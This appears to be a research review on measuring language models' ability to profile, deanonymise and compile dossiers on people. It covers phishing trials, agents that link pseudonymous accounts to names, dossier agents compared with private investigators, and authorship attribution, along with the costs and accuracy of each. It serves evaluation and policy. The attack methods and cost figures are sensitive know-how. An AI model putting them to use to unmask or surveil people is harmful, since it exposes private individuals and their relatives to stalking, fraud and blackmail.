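Trials of phishing, in which fake messages trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, come closer to real harm. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a trial with 101 people. The click rate was 12 per cent for ordinary spam, 54 per cent for emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet personalised automatically, 54 per cent for emails by human experts, and 56 per cent for emails the model produced with a person's help.

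The gap between 12 and 54 per cent doesn't measure how much a detailed profile adds, because the spam was also less well written and less relevant, so any competent email might have beaten it. The experts' emails were only partly personalised, with a few facts about the recipients, and did as well as the model's. But with about 25 people in each group, a rate of 54 per cent could be off by 20 points either way, so the trial could have missed a substantial benefit from fuller personalisation. The trial is better evidence that the model could replace an expert's labour.

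*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) used a survey to compare messages at four levels of workplace personalisation. People rated the most personalised messages as more convincing than the least personalised, and more often said they would click. Those who said they wouldn't click were also less likely to say they would report a message, rather than just delete it, as it became more personal. Details that were wrong or out of place raised suspicion. Only messages at the highest level mentioned a colleague, so the colleague's name may explain some of the effect. Participants also knew the messages were part of a study, and may not act at work as they said they would.

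Accuracy matters partly because wrong details make people suspicious, an effect the political experiments could easily miss. A scammer who sends condolences for a death that never happened has probably lost the target. For someone using a poor profiler, a general message may be safer than a personal one.

### A test that links the two steps

If evaluators test profiles and messages separately, they can't tell whether a profile inferred from someone's public posts is good enough to influence that person. They could test both steps together by asking volunteers to donate their posts and then trying, harmlessly, to persuade them.

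Donating to charity would be a suitable task. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) used donation appeals to compare language models with people at several levels of personalisation, and the models did better. In a profiling test, evaluators could give each volunteer five pounds to donate to one of two reputable charities. A model would then chat with the volunteer and argue for one charity, chosen at random. Nobody would lose anything if the model succeeded, and the evaluators could count actual donations instead of asking volunteers how persuaded they felt.

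Everyone would face the same model with the same instructions, but the profile it received would vary:

| Profile given to the model | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Inferred from the volunteer's own posts | The result of interest |
| Inferred from a stranger's posts | The effect of sounding personal without being accurate |
| None | The effect of a good general argument |
| The volunteer's own questionnaire answers | The most that better profiling could add |

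The stranger's profile is the most important control. Without it, information about the volunteer could seem to help when the model was only writing in a warmer, more personal style. The stranger should be of similar age and sex, or the test will mostly measure whether the model's writing suits the volunteer's age and sex. Wrong details can also put people off, so comparing the volunteer's own profile only with a stranger's would exaggerate how useful it was. Some volunteers therefore need to be given a model with no profile.

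The questionnaire answers would help explain a null result. If the model is no more persuasive with them, a better profiler wouldn't help it with this task. If it is more persuasive with them but not with the profile inferred from posts, the profiling is limiting it, and evaluators should repeat the test when a stronger model appears.

Such a test needs many people. Suppose half the volunteers choose the assigned charity when the model has a stranger's profile. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent, evaluators would need about 385 people in each group. They would need about 1,560 for a rise to 55 per cent, and over 39,000 for a rise of one percentage point, which is roughly the most that personalisation added in the large political experiments. Giving each volunteer several choices would reduce these numbers somewhat. A study of a few hundred people could rule out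 a large effect but not a small one.

Volunteers should know in advance that a model will try to persuade them and may use what it has inferred from their posts. They needn't know until afterwards whose profile the model was given. They should be able to rule out subjects and stop at any time, and the evaluators should leave out anyone in a crisis. People whose profiles are used with other volunteers also need protection, because a model given a profile that mentions someone's divorce might reveal it. Removing identifying and intimate details from every profile would prevent most of this, and doing it equally for all the groups would keep the comparison fair.

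These precautions make the test safer but less like the crime. People who expect persuasion are more guarded, and the model can't exploit their grief or fear. A positive result would therefore be stronger evidence than a negative one. Evaluators could study the forbidden tactics without exposing anyone to them by giving models invented customers, as Jiang and colleagues did, and counting how often the models exploit a weakness.

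Evaluators could use the same volunteers to test whether a model can identify who is easy to persuade. Before any conversation, the model would rank all the volunteers by how easy it predicted they would be to persuade. Among the volunteers who faced a model without a profile, the evaluators would then check whether those near the top of the ranking chose the assigned charity more often than those near the bottom. Such a ranking would help a fraudster choose recipients for a mass mailing, even if every message were identical.

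## What changes when the model can search the web?

Most of the tests described so far gave a model a fixed set of texts and scored what it inferred from them. Someone profiling a real person can also give the model a search engine to look up employers, relatives and old accounts and to check its guesses against other pages. Search makes the model much better at finding facts, but it also makes the score harder to interpret, because the model may have found a right answer on another page rather than inferred it from the person's writing.

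### A profiler that reads only one account

AutoProfiler, a system built by Du and colleagues, is a useful comparison because it reads one person's posts on one platform and doesn't search the web. They ran it with GPT-4 on 250 very active Reddit users, who had each written about 857 posts and comments. It inferred 86 characteristics per person on average, more than half of which concerned sensitive matters such as health, money and relationships.

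Nobody knew the true answers for these users, so two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the inferences. The system had rated 98 per cent of these 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, and the researchers accepted all of those. This shows that the inferences were reasonable readings of the posts, but some could still be wrong.

A test on 220 Twitter users had better answers to check the inferences against. Some of the users were academics and PhD students, so the researchers could compare the inferences with the users' homepages. When the system used GPT-5, about 90 per cent of these inferences were right. The other users were public figures, and for them GPT-4 judged whether each inference fitted its information about the person, which is weaker evidence. Both checks measure precision, so they don't count details the system missed.

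The researchers also tested whether the profiles were enough to identify someone. When told that a profile described a well-known public figure, GPT-4 gave the right name for 92 per cent of the profiles it had written itself. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary people, because a model's training data contains a great deal about a famous singer and probably nothing about a nurse in Leeds. For ordinary users, the researchers picked the ten Reddit users who looked easiest to identify and searched for them by hand. They narrowed each user down to fewer than five LinkedIn profiles, and in one case to a single profile.

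Du and colleagues report that users who reveal sensitive things tend to reveal little that identifies them, but their method would produce this reassuring pattern almost automatically. They scored each characteristic for how identifying and how sensitive it was, then averaged the scores for each user. If most characteristics are either identifying or sensitive, a larger share of one means a smaller share of the other. Averaging also ignores how much a user reveals, so someone who reveals 80 identifying facts and 80 sensitive ones gets the same averages as someone who reveals one of each, despite being in far more danger.

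### From an account to a name

Lermen and colleagues automated the search that Du and colleagues did by hand. This is hard to test on anonymous accounts because evaluators need to know who is behind each one, so their main test used Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model removed each user's name, username and personal links from the profile, but left in institutions, interests, demographic details and the names of people the user knew.

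The agent gave the correct name in 226 of 338 attempts, or 67 per cent. It gave a wrong name in 25, so its precision was 90 per cent. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars, which works out to roughly 1.50 to 6 dollars per correct name.

People who are trying to stay anonymous should be harder to find than the people in this test. A user who links to LinkedIn has no reason to be vague about an old employer or a conference talk, and removing the link doesn't remove those clues. Everyone in the test also had a public professional page for the agent to find, which many people don't. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, one of academics and one of people discussing their careers, the agent found only 25 to 52 per cent, with a precision of 72 to 90 per cent.

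The test on interviewed scientists comes closer to real anonymity, because these people had not linked their transcripts to their names. The agent gave names for 11 of the 33 scientists, and Lermen and colleagues judged nine to be right, though they could not confirm this. The 33 were not typical, because the researchers had chosen them from 125 for talking about their past research, and published research is easy to look up.

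Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate how many people an attacker would find. They argue, however, that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real accounts, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often there. Even if they are right, the precision will not carry over. In the Hacker News test, the agent gave a wrong name for 7.4 per cent of users. If it did so for everybody, and still found 67 per cent of those who can be found, then

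precision = (0.67 × findable share) / (0.67 × findable share + 0.074)

In the test, where everyone was findable, 90 per cent of the names the agent gave were correct. That would fall to 82 per cent if half the people were findable and to 47 per cent if only a tenth were. An attacker who used the agent on a forum where most people were too careful to be findable could therefore get more wrong names than right ones.

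An attacker could act only on the most confident matches. To study this, the researchers needed more accounts than they could get through LinkedIn links, so they split each Reddit user's history into two halves a year apart and had a system match the halves among 10,000 candidates. This method works for users who have never given their names, but two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's named and anonymous accounts. The full system matched about a third of users, and 99 per cent of its matches were correct.

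Lermen and colleagues also estimate that a simpler version would find 9 per cent of the matchable users at 90 per cent precision even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is fragile. Among a million users, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine, so 90 per cent precision would allow only one wrong name. The researchers tested the system on 5,000 users without a match. Even if it made no false matches among them, its actual rate of false matches could be as high as six in 10,000, or about 600 wrong names among a million users.

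It is also hard to tell how much the model contributed, because commercial search engines are opaque and a good one may account for much of the result. In a more controlled test, the researchers replaced the open web with a fixed list of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts and had the system find the accounts belonging to 987 LinkedIn profiles. Like a stalker, the system started with a name and looked for a pseudonym. At 99 per cent precision, it found 45 per cent of the accounts. Without the language model's reasoning about the candidates, it found 4 per cent, and an older method that used no language model found almost none. So the model did much more than pass on search results, at least in this test.

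### Dossiers on 140 volunteers

Paleka and colleagues started their agent with a person's name and enough other information to tell that person apart from namesakes. It then had to find out as much as possible about the person from online sources that anyone can query. According to a Russian news report on the study (Antipov, 2026, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*), the agent compiled dossiers on about 140 people who had consented in advance. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100.

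Of these volunteers, 89 read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. On average they rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable, and 12 per cent doubted that a specialist could do it at all. About 80 per cent saw at least one fact they considered extremely hard to find, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. Twenty-seven per cent saw a high potential for harm if the information came out.

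The agent found some things that people had deliberately kept quiet. It reconstructed the dates of one volunteer's relationships and found that two overlapped. It worked out the home address of another, who commented, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet". A third volunteer's dossier described their father's disappearance, which most of their friends didn't know about. Another dossier mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution.

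That relative had not volunteered. Evaluators who study people's own posts can limit the harm to others by collecting only what each volunteer wrote. This safeguard doesn't work for web search, because the agent also uses relatives' pages, and some of its most damaging findings are about the relatives.

The accuracy rating is less vulnerable to the Barnum effect than ratings of personality profiles, since a street address is either right or wrong. But a score of 8.2 out of 10 is an overall impression, not the share of statements that were true. It also doesn't measure how much the agent missed, since an accurate dossier can still omit the information a blackmailer would want. The 51 or so volunteers who didn't finish might have given different ratings, since they may have stopped because their dossiers were thin and dull, or because they were upsetting.

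The estimate of 30 hours is also uncertain, because the volunteers were guessing. At the rates of the study's investigators, 30 hours would cost about 2,200 dollars, or 22 times as much as the agent. But the volunteers were judging a 12,800-word document, which could take a person ten hours or more to write, even without the research. Half a page would be enough for a blackmailer.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to mislead the agent by planting a few harmless false details about one volunteer online, including an invented girlfriend and a changed birth year. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the agent noted in the dossier that the person was deliberately obscuring their tracks. The invented girlfriend was the only decoy with any effect, and it added only 5 per cent to the cost of the search. The volunteer gained almost nothing despite expert help, though one case can't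 show how well decoys work in general.

### What the agent got wrong

Almost 97 per cent of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossier, as one would expect from a long document that is mostly right. If 3 per cent of statements are false and the errors fall at random, a dossier of about 115 statements has a 97 per cent chance of containing at least one error. A text of 12,800 words probably contains several hundred statements.

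A more useful figure comes from a detailed check of 20 dossiers, which found that about 3 per cent of the statements were false and roughly another 2 per cent couldn't be settled. Even these figures depend partly on the volunteers' knowledge and candour. Volunteers may not know whether a claim about their grandfather is true, and someone whose affair appears in the dossier has a reason to deny it.

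The harm depends on which statements are wrong. In one dossier, the agent found a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat and identified the cat as the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer thought could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13 per cent of the false statements assessed could have done serious harm. If a dossier made one factual statement every 40 words, it would contain about 320 statements, ten of them false, and on average about one of those ten could do serious harm.

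A reader who doesn't know the person can't tell which ten claims are false, and the other 310 give them good reason to trust the document. This hardly matters to a burglar who wants an address, but it matters a great deal to an employer who commissions a dossier on each shortlisted candidate. On these figures, about three in four of those dossiers would contain at least one seriously harmful falsehood.

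If someone used one agent to name an account and another to investigate the name, the first agent's errors would carry over into the second agent's work. If they requested a dossier on each of the 251 names the agent gave for the Hacker News users, 25 of the dossiers would be about the wrong person. Those 25 could be as accurate as the rest, with a real address and real relatives, and still attribute a stranger's posts to the person named. Checking each statement in the dossier would not reveal the mistake, because the statements would be true of that person.

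### Against three professional investigators

Because accuracy ratings can't show whether the agent does better than a person would, Paleka and colleagues hired three professional private investigators at an average of 72 dollars an hour. The investigators and the agent had the same 88 questions to answer about seven of the volunteers, covering family ties, relationships, where they lived and other personal details. The investigators could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services.

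After about four hours on a case, the investigators had answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly, at an average cost of 284 dollars. The agent reached the same score for 16 dollars. With a budget of 70 dollars, it answered 78 per cent correctly, including 15 questions that none of the investigators had answered correctly.

The 88 questions come to between 12 and 13 per volunteer, which allows a rough calculation of what each right answer cost:

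| | Cost per person | Questions right | Cost per right answer | People covered by 10,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% | $41 | 35 |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% | $2.30 | 625 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | $7.10 | 142 |

Raising the agent's budget from $16 to $70 per person produced about three more correct answers per person, at nearly $19 each, or eight times the cost of the earlier answers. A stalker targeting one person would pay the $70, but a fraudster or a ministry interested in many people would do better with the smaller budget, which yields three times as many correct answers for the same total sum.

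The comparison is small, with 88 questions about only seven people. A score of 55 per cent could be off by about ten points even if the questions were independent. Because several questions concern the same person, one volunteer with an unusually rich online history could shift the result noticeably. Three investigators are also too few to represent a profession in which skill surely varies.

The investigators worked under tighter limits than usual. They couldn't interview people or visit places, which clients normally pay them to do, and they couldn't use some offline sources. A neighbour might have answered in five minutes a question that took the agent $20 of searching. The study therefore shows that the agent matches professionals at online research, but it doesn't show that the agent could replace them.

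The comparison may understate the change, though, because the investigators could use AI services, so their 55 per cent score already included some of whatever AI adds to an investigation. Investigators working as they did in 2020 might have scored lower or taken longer, and the cost gap would then have been more than eighteenfold.

Counting right answers also gives a wrong answer the same score as a blank one, even though a wrong address can do more harm by sending a stalker to a stranger's door. A fuller comparison would report the precision of both sides, as Lermen and colleagues did for names.

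### How much came from the person's own writing?

The agent's sources went well beyond what the volunteers had written. They included social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, some of which search past data leaks. Relatives and acquaintances had supplied some of the information without meaning to. The 78 per cent is therefore an upper bound on what the same agent could have answered from the volunteers' own public writing, and the true figure may be far lower.

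The result is an upper bound only for the kinds of facts the questions covered. A land register may contain someone's address, but no register records personality traits such as neuroticism. The results can't be used to estimate how well a model infers personality or susceptibility to scams, from posts or any other source.

Searching and inferring also reveal different things. An agent that had the name of the woman in the invented hospital post could probably find her job and her street, but it would be unlikely to learn that she lost her savings, which she has mentioned only on a forum under a pseudonym. A model that reads the forum post can infer the loss but not the street. A blackmailer needs both, so linking her account to her name would be the most dangerous step for her.

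Search also exposes people whom a test based on posts would count as safe. Du and colleagues point out that AutoProfiler is less effective against people who seldom post. But even if a man has never written anything online, his sister may have posted photographs of his wedding, his running club may publish its results, and his employer may list him on a staff page.

Evaluators can separate inference from search by running the agent twice on the same volunteers, first with only a stored copy of their posts and then with the web as well. The first score measures inference from writing, and the difference between the two measures what search adds. This is better than running the agent once with web access, having it record its source for every answer, and counting only the answers that came from the posts. That count would be too low, because an agent that finds an address in a register has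 no reason to work it out from three years of complaints about a bus route, even if it could have.

Both runs need the same questions, including some that the model can answer only from the writing, such as what worry the volunteer has mentioned on a forum. Asking only about addresses, relatives and past partners would favour search and make inference look unimportant for the people who have most to fear from it.

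### Score per dollar

Paleka and colleagues' most useful contribution to measurement is how they compared the agent with investigators. They found what it cost the agent to reach the same score as a professional on the same questions. Staab and colleagues and Du and colleagues reported larger savings, but they couldn't match scores this way because nobody had scored the manual work independently. The ratio of costs doesn't mean much when the person and the model haven't reached the same standard.

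The agent was tested at two budgets and the investigators at roughly one, so nobody knows what an investigator would score after sixteen hours. If an investigator matched the agent's 78 per cent in that time, the work would cost about 1,150 dollars, compared with 70 for the agent. That is about sixteen times as much, close to the earlier ratio. If investigators levelled off at 60 per cent however long they worked, they could not match the agent at any budget, and a cost ratio would no longer describe the difference. Evaluators should therefore test both the agent and the investigators at several budgets.

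Running costs also leave out the cost of building the agent. Paleka and colleagues haven't published theirs, so anyone who wanted one would have to build it. If that took $20,000 worth of work, savings of $268 per person would cover it after about 75 people. A criminal group could easily afford this, but the expense would deter most people with a single target until someone sold the agent as a service.

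The relevant price for profiling would be that of the cheapest model that matches an investigator's score and doesn't refuse the task, which isn't necessarily the best model. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) made a similar comparison for romance scams, between the cost of an AI agent and the cost of human labour in a scam centre. In its simulated online environment, the leading models' safeguards held, and very small models weren't capable enough to run the scam by themselves. Medium-sized open models could, and they cut the cost by more than 90 per cent. Real victims might see through an agent sooner than through a person, which would reduce the saving.

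Even a good price comparison leaves out the protection that a human investigator can give a person in danger. An investigator can turn away a client who seems to be hunting for a former partner, and can give evidence if the client later hurts someone. In the dossier study, 42 per cent of the volunteers thought AI assistants should usually refuse such requests, and 14 per cent thought they should usually help. An agent built on an open model with its refusals removed would run the search for anyone with 16 dollars.

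## Are models getting better at it, and why?

Newer models usually do better on profiling tests, but scores can also rise for reasons other than better inference. Evaluators may have given the model more text about each person, more time to reason or more money to spend on search. The model may also already have information about the person, because its training data included their other writing. To find out whether attribute inference itself is improving, evaluators have to change one of these factors at a time.

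### The same benchmarks on newer models

Du and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 under nearly identical conditions, giving both the same SynthPAI comments and the prompt that Staab and colleagues had used on Reddit users. Averaged over the eight attributes, accuracy was 78 per cent with GPT-4 and 80 per cent with GPT-5. Keeping GPT-4 but replacing the single prompt with their AutoProfiler system raised accuracy more, from 78 to 87 per cent.

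Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide a second series in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. They were testing ways to protect writers by altering their texts, so they first measured how well models could profile the writers from the unaltered texts. The table's first two columns of scores are theirs, and the last two come from Du and colleagues.

| Released | Model | SynthPAI, one prompt | Reddit, one prompt | SynthPAI, one prompt | SynthPAI, AutoProfiler |
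|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 66% | | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | | | 78% | 87% |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 (13B) | 45% | 63% | | |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 | | | 68% | 81% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | | | 73% | 83% |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | | | 73% | 78% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 71% | 79% | | |
| June 2024 | Qwen 2 | | | 67% | 78% |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 55% | 61% | | |
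| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 73% | | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | | | 80% | 90% |

Only scores in the same column are comparable, because researchers select and mark answers differently. For example, *Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025) reports 69 per cent on SynthPAI for what appears to be an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, while Yan and colleagues report 55 per cent for a model of that size. That gap is much larger than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

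The Reddit column is also imprecise. All its percentages match whole numbers out of 70, so the test probably had only about 70 items, and GPT-4o's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro amounts to four answers.

Scores for the leading models of 2026 are scarce, partly because researchers mostly use these benchmarks to compare methods, which is easier when everyone uses the same older model. As late as September 2026, Khan and colleagues ran every profiler they compared on GPT-4o. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, included a newer model, Google's small Gemma 4, in a test on 525 synthetic texts. Larger models generally did better within a family, but Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, beat a Qwen 3 model with 14 billion. However, Gemma 4 also graded many of the answers, including its own.

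### Why the scores flatten

In the first column, accuracy rose by 26 points from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than GPT-4o a year later. In the third column, GPT-5 scored two points higher than GPT-4. Even that small gain may not be real, because GPT-5 may have trained on SynthPAI, which had been public for a year when the model came out.

Accuracy could plateau because the models can't infer any more from the texts, because some of the labels are wrong, or because the texts don't contain the answers. AutoProfiler's results show that the plateau at about 80 per cent came mostly from how the researchers used the models. With the same comments and labels, GPT-5 reached 90 per cent. Its accuracy on occupation rose from 78 per cent to 97.5 per cent, so the comments must have contained enough information to identify nearly all the occupations.

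The remaining errors are harder to explain. Yukhymenko and colleagues kept only the labels that a human had guessed correctly from the comments, so most of the comments should contain enough evidence. But some of those guesses were probably lucky, especially for income, which has only a few categories. GPT-5 reached only 79 per cent on income.

Evaluators could compare the answers marked wrong from several strong models. If the models all give the same answer and cite the same passage, the label is worth rechecking. If the models give different answers, the text probably doesn't contain enough information to determine the right one. This check would miss mistakes that models and annotators share.

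Noisy labels in the original Reddit data leave little room for higher scores. GPT-4 already matched the annotators' labels almost as often as the annotators matched each other's, so flat scores on that benchmark would not show that models had stopped improving.

Evidence of improvement is weaker for the characteristics that matter most to many people who would misuse profiling, such as personality. In the Facebook test by Peters and Matz, GPT-4 judged personality only slightly better than GPT-3.5. Later personality tests used different people and kinds of text, so their results are hard to compare with that one.

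Giving the same model more text or a larger budget can also raise its scores, as the tests of political attitudes and of search agents showed. Unless evaluators held both constant, these gains would look like progress in the models on a chart of scores by release date.

### Naming the writer from one text

Models are now very good at recognising writers. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other samples of the person's writing.

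The study also tested models on text written by AI. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 per cent of fully AI-generated texts, as many as the specialised detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged about one human text in 10,000. Claude Fable 5.2 could name the company whose model had written a text, almost without error for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but only 35 per cent of the time for eight other labs. This ability has improved steeply since 2024, but it doesn't involve profiling a person, and its improvement doesn't show that models have got better at naming human authors, which the study tested on only six models, all released between September and November 2026.

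The test on human authors used 18,677 texts that were either private or published after 22 September 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 came out. The table shows how often five of the models named the right person.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,136 unpublished conference reviews | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% | 5% |
| 398 private reviews by six researchers | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 3% |
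| 789 published reviews* | 39% | 28% | 31% | 24% | 10% |
| 90 research papers* | 57% | 43% | 40% | 29% | 10% |
| 206 stories | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% | 2% |
| 1,258 Reddit comments | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

\* Excluding texts that Pangram labelled as AI-written.

The conference reviews came from ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. The 3,342 people who wrote them expected to stay anonymous. One of the researchers had co-chaired the conference's programme and ran the models on the reviews himself, with ethics approval. Fable 5.2's score of 55 per cent counts names with abbreviated first names or missing middle names as correct. The score would be 50 per cent if only exact matches counted.

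An attacker could identify more reviewers by using the conference's public list of them. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55 to 76 per cent. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible accuracy was 84 per cent. The model therefore named the right person for about nine in ten of the reviews written by people on the list.

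On Reddit, accuracy depended heavily on how much the person had posted in the same forum over 12 months. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69 per cent of comments by people with more than 500 posts and comments there, 13 per cent for those with 1 to 50, and 2 per cent for those with none. Every comment tested was at least 200 words long, far longer than most Reddit comments. Naming the account is less serious than naming a reviewer, because Reddit already displays the username beside the comment. It becomes dangerous when the model connects someone's second pseudonym to their first.

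Since the texts were private or new, the models are unlikely to have memorised them. They recognised the writers from other work, often with help from clues in the text. One published review contained the words "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable 5.2 combined this with a specialist point about economic growth and the British spelling, and correctly named the writer. Inferring the writer's attributes reduced the number of candidates, and the model then used its knowledge of researchers in that field to identify the person.

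Opus 5.5 usually could not identify a paper's author just from knowing who works on the subject. For 34 human-written papers, it named one of the authors 12 per cent of the time from five keywords, 53 per cent from the title and abstract, and 76 per cent from the main text.

### Familiarity and reasoning

The researchers separately gave each model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the author of 76 per cent of the ICML reviews written by people it rated 3, and of none written by people it rated 0. For Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5's rating was a better predictor of whether it would identify the person than how much they had posted.

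More reasoning mainly helped with people the model had a little information about. The table shows Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit comments at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Fable 5.2's familiarity with the account | Low | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| A little | 8% | 7% | 18% | 38% |
| Moderate | 70% | 72% | 71% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 90% | 90% | 89% |

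Desai and colleagues compare this to factual questions, where reasoning helps models retrieve rare facts more than well-known ones. The rise from 8 to 38 per cent is based on very few people, though. Only 19 accounts in that row had valid answers at both the lowest and highest effort, and on those, accuracy rose from 8 to 44 per cent.

### When a profiling test measures memory

A model that recognises someone may answer from memory, which can raise its score considerably. Suppose a model recognises 10 per cent of the volunteers and gets 95 per cent of their attributes right, and correctly infers 60 per cent of everyone else's. Its score is 63.5 per cent. If its successor recognises 30 per cent of the volunteers but infers no better, the score rises to 70.5 per cent.

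Tests on prolific writers are the most likely to have this problem. If someone used Fable 5.2 to profile the very active Reddit users that Du and colleagues studied, its answers might depend heavily on information about those accounts in its training data. The model probably wouldn't recognize the writer of the invented hospital post if she rarely posts, so a score that depends on recognition would overstate what a stranger could learn about her.

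It isn't possible to tell from the answers alone which process produced them. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o about 303 ordinary Europeans, giving it their names and none of their writing. It got their sex right 94 per cent of the time and their sexual orientation right 83 per cent of the time. Most of these answers probably didn't come from memory, because a first name usually indicates sex, and always answering "heterosexual" would be right for most people. A correct full date of birth would be stronger evidence of memory, since the chance of guessing one is less than one in 35,000.

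Evaluators can control for recognition in several ways, but none is enough alone. Posts published after the model's release can't have been in its training data, but the model can still recognise the writer, as the Reddit results show. Recruiting people who have written little in public helps more. They also give the model less evidence to infer from, so evaluators should compare them with prolific writers on samples of equal length.

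Asking the model beforehand how well it knows each volunteer is easy, but the answers can be misleading. Of the 126 Reddit comments that Gemini 4 Argon attributed correctly, 70 were by accounts it had rated below 1.5 out of 3 for familiarity. Evaluators should also show the model the posts and ask who wrote them, at the highest reasoning effort available. They should ask both questions in sessions separate from the profiling, because the name could otherwise influence the profile. Volunteers also have to agree to their usernames being sent to the model's developer.

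Results also depend on how evaluators access the model. Fable 5.2 failed to answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when they used the ordinary programming interface. Evaluators who test only through Claude Code could mistake refusals for a failure to recognise anyone.

Another control is to give the model only the username and ask for the person's attributes, as Staufer and colleagues did with names. If the model gets as many right as it does with the posts, the posts added nothing. A low score is less conclusive, because a passage of someone's writing may trigger recall of memorized information when the username doesn't.

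Paraphrasing removes some of the style by which a model recognises a writer. When Argon rewrote the Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's success rate at naming the accounts fell from 17 to 10 per cent. Opus 5.5 could still name the author of most stories by writers it knew very well, getting 32 of 34 right before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Paraphrasing may also remove evidence of personality, so a lower trait score after rewriting doesn't prove that the model had recognised the writer.

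For checkable facts, evaluators could instead change the evidence. If a volunteer's posts point to Leeds, they could replace the local references with ones to Cork. If a model still answers Leeds rather than Cork, it is probably relying on memorized information about the volunteer instead of inferring from the text.

After these checks, evaluators should report separate scores for the people the model recognised and the people it didn't. Recognition is a real danger to prolific writers, so excluding the recognised people would understate the risk.

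### What a forecast can rest on

The safest forecast is that profiling people as well as today's models do will get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. In one estimate, it falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the score. In another, it falls by a factor of 24.5 a year for one mathematics test and by a factor of 3.23 for a harder one.

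Du and colleagues' figure of 59 cents per profile is based on June 2024 prices. If the cost of a profile of the same quality has fallen by a factor of 3.23 a year, it would be about three cents by December 2026, and profiling 100,000 accounts would cost about 3,100 dollars instead of 59,000. At a factor of ten a year, those 100,000 profiles would cost less than 200 dollars. These rates come from other tasks, so they give only a rough estimate for profiling. They also cover only the cost of running the model, and database fees for a search agent may not fall at all.

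The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several general measures, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. With AutoProfiler, the open model Llama 3 inferred personal attributes on SynthPAI about as well as GPT-4 did with a single prompt. The ability to recognise authors may spread to open models more slowly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model that Desai and colleagues asked to name human authors, named 5 per cent of the ICML reviewers.

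Forecasting how accurate the best models will become is much harder. Fable 5.2 named almost twice as many Reddit accounts as Opus 5.5, which came out seven weeks earlier, but it also used more reasoning by default. At medium effort, on accounts each model had at least some familiarity with, Fable 5.2 was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for Opus 5.5, so reasoning probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Desai and colleagues see no signs of a plateau, but six models released within three months can't show whether accuracy on human authors is close to one.

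People may also let models write more of their posts, and their style would then reveal less about them. Pangram labelled about half of the 1,559 published reviews as AI-written, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5 per cent of those. But a model-written post about night shifts and a lost carer would still contain the same facts.

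## Where should the line for deployment be drawn?

If profiling gets cheaper every year, developers and regulators have to decide how good a model must be at it before it needs safeguards or is too risky to release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a framework that sets thresholds for making these decisions about dangerous capabilities, but none includes a threshold for profiling.

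### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The 2023 version also covered persuasion, which is closer to profiling, but OpenAI dropped that category and now deals with persuasion mainly through its usage rules. OpenAI has since published a second document on how its practices fit new laws, but it still calls the 2025 framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the thresholds it recently revised concern the automation of AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons.

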